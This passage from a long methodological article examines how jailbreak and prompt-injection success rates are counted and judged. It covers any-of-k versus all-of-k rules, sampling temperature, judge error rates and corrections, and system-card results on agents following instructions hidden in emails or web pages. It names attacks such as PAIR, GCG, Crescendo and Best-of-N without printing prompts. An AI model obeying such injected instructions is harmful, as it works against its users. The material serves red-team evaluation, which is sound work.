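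The any-of-49 rate can rise while the single-attempt rate stays flat because temperature changes how failures are spread across requests. At low temperatures, p was close to zero for many requests. At higher temperatures, p fell for many of the requests that had often succeeded and rose slightly above zero for others that had almost never succeeded, so the average stayed about the same.

Here is an invented example with two requests:

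| Setting | p for request A | p for request B | Average p | Average any-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Medium temperature | 39% | 1% | 20% | 69% |
| High temperature | 30% | 10% | 20% | 99.7% |

Request A is almost certain to produce a harmful answer at least once in 49 attempts whether its p is 40% or 30%, so its any-of-49 figure barely falls. Request B's chance of producing at least one harmful answer rises from 0 to 39% when its p goes from 0 to 1%, and to 99.4% when its p reaches 10%.

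With an average p of 20%, the any-of-49 rate can range from 20%, if a fifth of the requests always fail and the rest never do, to 99.998%, if every request fails 20% of the time. A tester therefore can't work out one rate from the other without knowing how p varies between requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rates came from combining more random settings with many attempts, not from the settings alone. This narrows the original finding without overturning it. Someone who can set the temperature and try 49 times still gains from raising the temperature. But the 13B results give little reason to think that a user who asks once is at much greater risk at one ordinary setting than at another.

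### Repeating the plain request as a baseline

A common way to show that a jailbreak works is to compare it with the plain request. Chu's study tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models and gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request. The plain requests got one attempt each, and 31% of them succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the study's 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had reached 88% on this model, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over plain requests could therefore have come from the extra attempts.

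The 83% and the 88% came from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses but did not measure this. High temperatures also tend to make text less coherent. Over 50 attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses would count 39% of the requests that never produced a harmful answer as successes. The 160 requests include the political ones above and others about matters such as dating apps, so the 83% does not measure how dangerous the model is. It is more useful for comparison with the jailbreaks, which started from the same kinds of request.

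Repeating the plain request is a good baseline because it needs no skill and no access to the model's weights. If a jailbreak gets 50 attempts per request, the plain request should also get 50, with the same judge and at a temperature the attacker could choose. Only the difference between the two success rates is evidence that the jailbreak has any effect. Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a stronger baseline, Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt before each attempt.

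The same check is useful to a tester who has found a single failure. Suppose a plain request has a p of 5%, and a tester tries it once in each of 30 role-play framings that do not change p. There is a 79% chance that at least one framing will seem to work, and the tester may conclude that it is a jailbreak. To test that conclusion, the tester should send the successful framing and the plain request many more times each. If the model fails at about the same rate on both, the failure is real but the framing did not cause it, and a fix aimed at the framing would leave the problem in place.

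### Choosing a counting rule

The right counting rule depends on the question. The table shows which rule fits each question and the result that rule gives for a prompt that fails 5% of the time.

| Question | Counting rule | Result if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a user who asks once to get a harmful answer? | Single attempt | 5% |
| How likely is a persistent attacker to get at least one? | Any-of-k (here k = 100) | 99.4% |
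| How likely is the prompt to work every time? | All-of-k (here k = 10) | About 10⁻¹³ |
| Can the model produce this output at all? | None | One verified example is enough |

To estimate a single user's exposure, the tester should average the single-attempt rate over the requests that users actually send. Averaging over a collection of harmful requests will greatly overstate the risk to ordinary users, who rarely send them.

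For a persistent attacker, k should be the number of attempts the attacker could realistically make before running out of money or losing the account. If nobody knows that number, it is better to report the rate for several values of k. Any-of-k also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. An insult is easy to recognize, but a person who gets 99 wrong sets of technical instructions and one right one may not know which to follow. In generation exploitation, a scoring model chose one response for the judge to evaluate, so the 89% success rate is more realistic than a rate that counts any success among the 392.

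All-of-k fits someone who needs a dependable exploit, for instance to build it into an automated tool.

An existence proof needs no rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red-teaming that produces success rates that someone might compare.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of their released code. Beyer and colleagues list mixing up single-attempt and many-attempt results among the common faults in safety evaluations. Papers can also use the same name for different counting rules. Chu's study and the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreak prompts, both report a "Top-1" rate. In Chu's study, a request counts as a success if any version of the jailbreak works on it. In the GPTFuzzer paper, Top-1 is the success rate of the best template over all requests.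 If one template works only on request A and another only on request B, the rate for these two requests is 100% by Chu's definition and 50% by GPTFuzzer's.

The GPTFuzzer researchers also picked the best template using the same requests on which they reported its score. Some of that score will be luck, so the template will tend to do worse on new requests.

Other details can matter about as much as the counting rule. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B and counted an attack as successful if the prompt from any step of the search worked. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable choices such as how to format the conversation or whether to compress the model's weights. Leaving out the system message, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

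A tester who has recorded the number of failures can estimate the any-of-k rate afterwards. If c of n responses to a prompt were failures, the estimate for any k up to n is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses that contain no failure. With 3 failures in 20 responses, the estimate for any-of-5 is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or 60%. The reverse doesn't work: a log that contains only "at least one of the 20 failed" can't tell anyone whether the count was 1 or 20. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments partly for this reason, since the existing data were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

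### What developers report

Some AI developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The best examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks that people wrote during public competitions against other models. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 0.4% chance, 15 attempts would succeed 5.8% of the time. The reported figure is a little lower, probably because successes cluster in the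 weaker scenarios. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November.)

Anthropic also reports tests against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trained on the test scenarios themselves. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario, and the card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Some of the tests also used probes, which are filters that look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. These are some of the results:

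| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding | Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 without thinking | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 with thinking | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 with thinking and probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
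| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 with thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |

In the first coding test, fewer than one in ten attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but more than three-quarters of the scenarios had at least one successful attempt. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, all 40 would almost certainly have failed within 200 attempts. Nine did not, so the successes must have been concentrated in the others.

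The results for the stronger attacker show how a large k can hide a real improvement. Probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by 80%, yet every scenario failed at least once. By the scenario count alone, the probes would appear to do nothing, and Sonnet 5 would look no safer than Opus 5. An attacker with 200 attempts at the same target would get through either way. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and are more likely to be caught if they keep trying. For an attacker who sends one email to thousands of inboxes, the share of successful attempts is more relevant because it gives the expected share of agents that will follow the hidden instructions.

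In the computer-use test, the ranking depends on the counting rule. Fable 5.1 had two successful attacks, each in a different scenario, and Opus 5 had five, all in one scenario, so Fable 5.1 ranks better by attempts but worse by scenarios. Anthropic reasonably treats the difference in attempts as noise. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the seven successes were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen 45% of the time.

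The 9.26% in the coding results is a fair measurement of the product under this attack, but it mostly measures Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. In the first coding test, this happened for 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself, although the filter may have left it with the easier ones.

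An earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Opus 4.6, also showed a large effect of repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that in a computer-use test without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then.

Not all developers publish this kind of breakdown. VentureBeat later compared safety documents and found that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for prompt injection, and that Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

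Anthropic's reporting is also less detailed outside prompt injection. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1's sister configuration, 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reports that the model refused 90.3% of the time. The remaining 59 or so of the 610 responses could have come from about six requests that the model never refused, or from 59 requests that it failed to refuse once each. The any-of-10 success rate would be about 10% in the first case and 97% in the second, but the published average would be the same.

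## How the scorer can create or hide a failure

Every failure rate depends on the judge that labeled the responses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Leon Tu Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attack with two judges and got success rates of 96.0% and 2.7%.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen's team ran eight jailbreaks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. Their simplest judge, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the common refusal phrases on a list. The second judge, a trained classifier from Huang's generation exploitation study, gives each response a risk score and counts any score above 0.5 as a success. The last judge was Qwen3 30B, a larger model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric, the scoring instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024).

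The rubric asks whether the response refuses (r is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a response with top marks for both specificity and convincingness scores 1. Nguyen's team counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so the specificity and convincingness ratings had to add up to at least 7. Under the rubric, the judge must also treat a response as a refusal if it gives no specific information that would help with the request.

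The table shows the share of the 150 model-request pairs that each judge counted as successes. It is better for comparing judges than for comparing attacks, because the attacks had different numbers of attempts.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
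| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric. The team read the 50 Vicuna responses given to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations, the model returned a reworded version of the request. A response like this contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes, so it must have accepted at least 21 of the 31 translations. A tester who repeated these prompts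 and scored the responses by keywords would have found a very stable failure that was mostly a scoring error.

Keyword matching can also miss real failures, because a harmful answer may begin with an apology. On Vicuna, keyword matching counted the persuasion attack as successful for 92% of requests, while the rubric judge counted it as successful for 100%. The 100% is a little suspicious, because the judge gave all 50 requests the maximum score and was the same Qwen3 model that had written the persuasive prompts. Nguyen's team hadn't checked this judge against human labels, and they point out that disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong.

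The ranking also reversed when the team gave both attacks the same limit on responses. On Vicuna, the fictional scenario had scored 32% under the rubric with one response per request, and rewriting had scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The team then allowed both attacks up to five responses, which cut rewriting to a single search. The fictional scenario rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Because this changed the structure of the search as well as the number of responses, the experiment can't separate their effects.

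The team did not test any of these differences for statistical significance or repeat the full experiment. With 50 requests, the Wilson intervals are 21% to 46% versus 50% to 76% in the original comparison, and 52% to 78% versus 8% to 29% in the revised one. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, but the intervals don't account for errors in the judge's labels.

### Why repetition adds false positives

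Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase.

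A manual review put the success rate at about 42%, though the reviewer had no written criteria. The review suggests that much of the judge's 50% was real, which the judge's figure alone could not show. If the judge scored all 100 responses to each request, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce a 50% success rate even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

The any-of-k formula also gives the chance of at least one false alarm in k harmless responses, with the judge's false positive rate in place of p:

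| False positive rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

A judge that is right about 99% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a batch of 100. This figure assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so false alarms will be common on some prompts and rare on others. This is a particular problem for a tester with one suspicious prompt, because the judge may wrongly flag nearly every response to it.

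Missed failures matter most under all-of-k. If a judge catches 90% of failures, a prompt that fails every time will still pass as safe 65% of the time under all-of-10.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Let a be the true share of responses that are failures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The judge will on average report a rate of

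TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

When failures are rare, false positives make up most of the measured failure rate. With a true positive rate of 0.9, a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true failure rate of 1%, the measured rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the flagged responses are harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The researchers also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for a harmful answer, but rarely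 made this mistake with other models.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for a:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. If the measured rate is 10%, the TPR 0.9 and the FPR 0.05, the true rate is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge flags 100, of which about 53 are real failures and 47 are false alarms. It also misses about six failures.

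The tester has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. If m is the measured rate among n responses, and people have labeled h harmless responses and u failures to check the judge, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/h + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/u ] / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the tester in the example above has scored 1,000 responses and has 100 labels of each kind. The 95% range is then 5.9% plus or minus 5.2 percentage points, or roughly 1% to 11%. Scoring 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 narrows the margin only to 4.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR. Scoring 1,000 responses but labeling 400 harmless ones instead of 100 narrows it to 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample first and using the results to decide which kind of label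 to collect more of.

The correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula divides every error by their difference. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. The formula can also give a negative rate. With the error rates in the example, a measured rate of 3% would be corrected to −2.4%, which means only that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure.

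Using a judge's error rates from another model's answers is risky for the same reason. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between TPR and FPR was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, where the judge was barely better than guessing. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates for one model to both gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was more accurate. These were knowledge questions, but the arithmetic is the same for safety tests.

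Even with accurate error rates, the correction adjusts only the total. It can't identify which of the 100 flagged responses are real failures.

### How accurate model judges are

Judges with similar overall accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, used GPT-5.4 mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted a response as a success only if it passed all three thresholds. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defense for models that take audio input, compared a model judge with human labels.

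| | Timm and colleagues | *SARSteer* |
|---|---|---|
| Responses labeled | 600 | 500 |
| Agreement with people | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 2.3% (8 of 354) | 13.7% (43 of 314) |
| Failures missed | 23.6% (58 of 246) | 1.6% (3 of 186) |

Timm's judge errs mostly by missing failures, while *SARSteer*'s errs mostly by reporting failures that didn't happen. Timm's judge missed 33% of failures in biology but 11% in cybersecurity.

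*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) likewise found that accuracy can be misleading. On a test set where most jailbreaks had failed, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but 35% of the responses it flagged were harmless. The best judge in the study, JADES, was 95.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study ran five attacks on four open models, and people labeled 6,642 responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced sample of these responses, which the judges labeled correctly only a little more than half the time on average.

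These figures don't necessarily contradict accuracies of around 90%. The study kept only flagged responses, which left out the plain refusals that fill most test sets and that judges usually get right. But a tester investigating a suspicious answer is often also looking at a response that a judge has already flagged. Asking several more model judges may not help, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong.

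The errors also changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how a judge can hide failures. Eight model judges labeled the same 900 jailbreak responses from Gemma 3 12B as refuse, evasive, comply or gibberish. Claude Opus 5 labeled 19.9% of them as comply, and Llama 3.1 8B labeled none. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the responses, but a judge that called every response a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. On another 900 responses, from Qwen 2.5 7B, the reported compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the judge.

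The smaller judges mostly relabeled harmful answers as evasive, especially answers written as fiction or history. The reference judge labeled 26 of Qwen's fictional answers as "comply". Llama 3.1 8B gave none of them that label, while gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave it to all 26. Bin Safi did not treat any judge as ground truth, but human annotators found more compliance than the reference judge (27.1% compared with 16.5% on the Qwen sample), which suggests that the lowest compliance counts were wrong.

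A tester can catch this problem just by counting how often the judge uses each label. Llama labeled about 180 of the Gemma responses "evasive" and none "comply", which is a good reason to read some of the evasive ones.

### Checking a judge against human labels

People need a written definition of failure to label answers consistently. For example, a model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it instead. Bin Safi found that labeling such answers "evasive" rather than "refuse" raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

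Timm and colleagues counted a response as a failure only if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the original goal. Their labelers ignored disclaimers and openings that merely sounded helpful. For technical requests, the answer also had to be detailed enough for an expert to check, though nobody checked whether it was correct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labelers could count an answer as harmful even if it was partial and carried warnings, or if its instructions wouldn't work. Even fewer of the flagged responses would probably have counted as failures under Timm's definition.

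*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data company Scale AI, recommends grading how harmful the request is before reading the response. Otherwise, the request looks more malicious than it was if the answer is dangerous, and more innocent if the answer is harmless.

The tester should keep the wording of the judge's instructions fixed during a test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges and found that they reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewording of the rules as to real changes in them. The tester should also record the judge's version and temperature, since Larsen found that a judge that samples its verdicts can label identical responses differently.

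At least two people should label a sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the target model. In the FAR.AI study, five red-teamers first labeled the same ten examples and discussed their disagreements. They then divided up the 600 responses, and a second person labeled 20% of them.

Human labels can be wrong too. Timm's team later relabeled the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeler had disagreed. The reviewers saw neither verdict, and 18 labels changed. The first round had found five failures in a random sample of 100 GPT-5.5 responses, and the second round found none. Because the team rechecked only the disagreements, every correction made the judge look more accurate. Also relabeling a random sample of the agreements would have shown whether people and the judge were making the same mistakes.

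Researchers usually summarize agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and Pₑ is the share expected if each labeler assigned labels at random at their own overall rates. *AdversaBench* (2026) calls values above 0.8 strong agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. Timm's labelers reached 0.80.

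Kappa is hard to interpret when failures are rare. Suppose two people label 100 responses and each marks two as failures, but they choose different ones. They agree on 96% of the responses, but the agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is about −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports values like this for rare violations by coding agents. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa. A judge with a high kappa can still err mostly in one direction. *SARSteer*'s judge had a kappa of 0.81 but wrongly flagged 13.7% of harmless responses.

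Full counts of correct and incorrect labels are more useful than error rates alone, because readers can calculate the rates from them. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 labeled responses. The false positive rate is usually the share of harmless responses that were labeled as failures, and the false negative rate is the share of failures that were labeled as harmless. Calculated that way from the study's other figures, both rates are about 13%.

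How the tester chooses the sample also affects the judge's measured error rates. For the two models that failed most often, Timm's team chose responses so that the judge had flagged about half of them. If the judge flags far fewer in ordinary use, the unadjusted counts will make its false positive rate look too high and its miss rate too low. A random sample avoids this, and so does weighting the flagged and unflagged responses by their real shares of all responses.

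The tester should calculate the scorer's error rates separately for each target model and attack. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.27 million responses and found that the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini's judgments matched people's especially poorly on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3, while Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

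Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defense. That is a reasonable minimum for estimating an average, but it is too few to trust a verdict that counts a prompt as a failure if any of 100 attempts is flagged. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on 100 harmless responses, its false positive rate could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the judge would flag 95% of harmless prompts at least once in 100 attempts.

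Someone should therefore read every response that decides a verdict. Under any-of-k this is often manageable, because the reviewer can check a request's flagged responses one at a time and stop at the first confirmed failure. To measure p, the tester has to review all the flagged responses or correct the total for judge errors.

A clean result also needs checking, because failures the judge missed will otherwise go unseen. The tester can read a random sample of the unflagged responses. If a sample of 100 contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of missed failures, so 1,000 unflagged responses could still include about 30.

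## Requiring the same prompt to succeed ten times

The target model and the judge can both vary between runs, so a tester might count an attack as successful only if it succeeds several times in a row. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose this all-of-k rule in *The Great Pretender*, arguing that a prompt that works once in ten attempts should not score the same as one that works every time. This is a fair criticism of single-attempt testing, but their evaluation repeated the judging and not the attack, and the rule discards many serious failures.

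### The Qualcomm experiment

Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks using a subset of the requests in JailbreakBench: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (which searches through a branching tree of prompts) and Crescendo (which builds up to the request over several turns). They targeted five open models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two versions of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. For each jailbreak prompt, they collected up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if all k verdicts were "harmful", with k set to 1, 5 or 10.

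Moving from one verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 tested combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The largest drop was for Best-of-N on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

An all-of-k rate can only stay level or fall as k grows, because each extra verdict is another chance to disqualify the prompt. The size of the fall is more informative, and very little inconsistency can produce a fall like PAIR's. If 98% of the prompts had produced harmful responses, and the judge had randomly called each of those responses harmless 2% of the time, the rate would have been 96% with one verdict and 80% with ten.

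### Why the rates fell

With the judge's temperature at zero, the success rate was the same with ten verdicts as with one in every combination. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the judge's randomness had caused the whole drop.

This result also indicates that the judge was labeling the same response ten times. The team's abstract says the rate drops when a prompt "needs to succeed on more than one attempt", and one passage mentions generating the response again. But if each verdict had been on a new response, the rates would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge, unless every prompt either always or never succeeded. That is very unlikely across 11 combinations when the target model samples its responses at random. The flat curves are no evidence that the target models were stable, because the test gave the models no chance to answer differently.

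The judge's temperature can greatly affect how often ten verdicts on the same response agree. Suppose the judge gives its verdict as a single token, and at temperature 1 the "harmful" token has a 90% probability for a certain response. At temperature 0 the judge always picks that token, so all ten verdicts are "harmful". At 0.5 the token's probability is 98.8%, and all ten verdicts are "harmful" 88% of the time. At 1, this happens only 35% of the time.

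In the experiment, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut success rates by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo had the largest drop, from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts. If every response the judge flagged at temperature 0 had the same chance of being labeled harmless at temperature 1, a 9% chance per verdict would be enough to produce that drop.

According to the paper's introduction, a higher judge temperature inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. The results section instead gives the 54 points as a decrease when ten "harmful" verdicts are required, which fits the arithmetic. A higher temperature can raise the single-verdict rate because a response that the judge leans towards calling harmless will sometimes get a "harmful" verdict, but such a response will almost never get ten in a row.

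The percentages are uncertain because the prompt set was apparently very small. An appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts, each attacked with five seeds, but the results section refers to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". The rates quoted above are all multiples of 2%, which fits ten prompts with five seeds each. In that case, the Wilson interval around PAIR's 80% runs from 67% to 89%, which is still too narrow because the five runs of each prompt aren't independent.

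Having only ten prompts weakens the seed analysis most. Success rates usually differed by no more than 20 points, or two prompts, between seeds, but by up to 50 points with Best-of-N and the larger judge. Monteuuis and colleagues say that researchers who only want to rank attacks need not report the seed, but ten prompts are too few to support such general advice. Their advice to report k and the judge's temperature is better founded, because it follows from how the rule works.

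### Three ways to repeat a test ten times

"The prompt succeeded ten times" can describe three different experiments.

| Design | What can vary | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One response, ten verdicts | The judge | Would the judge label this response the same way again? |
| Ten responses, one verdict each | The target model and the judge together | How often does this prompt produce a response that the judge flags? |
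| Several responses, several verdicts each | Both, measured separately | How much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the judge? |

A tester who wants to know whether a failure is stable needs to run the same prompt again and judge the new responses. Judging one response repeatedly would make a one-off anomaly look like a stable failure. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in a thousand times and the tester happens to see it, a good judge will call that answer harmful ten times out of ten.

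*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that a judge can grade consistently even when the models' results change between runs. The same judge graded a set of saved responses five times and gave the same verdict every time for 98.67% of them. One model had a low rate of unsafe answers in that set, but not when the researchers repeated the test or when they sampled eight responses per prompt. The original test and the repeat both used greedy decoding, the setting that should vary least, yet the ranking of the models changed.

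Judging one response repeatedly is still a useful check on the judge, but there are easier ways to remove the judge's randomness. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) sets its judges to temperature 0. If the judge is an open model, the tester can also read the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens, as *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) does. This gives in one step the figure that repeated verdicts only estimate. A commercial model may still be somewhat random at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting, and the responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

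If a tester collects several verdicts on a response, averaging them is better than requiring them to be unanimous. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread between scores for the same response grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average score tracked the intended level of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) equally well at all three temperatures. The test was fairly easy because the responses came from three widely separated levels, but it shows that averaging can cancel random noise that would cause a unanimity rule to discard cases.

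### Where to spend a limited number of verdicts

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for the random error in a benchmark score. For a single prompt with m responses and r verdicts on each, leaving aside consistent differences between judges, it reduces to

variance of the average = (variance between responses)/m + (variance between verdicts)/(m × r)

Judging the same responses repeatedly reduces only the error from the judge, while sampling more responses also reduces the error from variation between responses. If a prompt fails half the time and the judge mislabels responses at random 2% of the time, ten verdicts on one response estimate the failure rate with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, hardly better than a single verdict. One verdict on each of ten responses reduces that to 16 points.

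In a Microsoft experiment reported in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots questions about office documents. They collected three sets of responses from each chatbot and graded each set three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of responses as between gradings of the same set, so the researchers recommend using the budget to collect new responses rather than regrade existing ones. They calculated confidence intervals from the three sets, which gave a margin of 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Treating all nine gradings as independent would have given a margin of about 0.3 points, greatly understating the uncertainty.

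These were not safety tests, and the balance between variation in responses and variation in judges can differ. Zhu and colleagues found almost no variation between responses when Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered ordinary conversational questions, while the choice of judge made a large difference. Quality scores may hide more variation than safety verdicts do, because two different answers can be equally good, whereas a harmful request can get a refusal in one run and instructions in the next. Still, a tester who can collect extra verdicts should get them from a different judge. With five verdicts per question, Zhu and colleagues found that a single judge and the full panel of five judges ranked different models first in 51% of resampled comparisons. When they gave each new response to the next judge in rotation, the figure fell to 20%. Neither method corrects mistakes that all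 the judges share.

### What the all-of-ten rule discards

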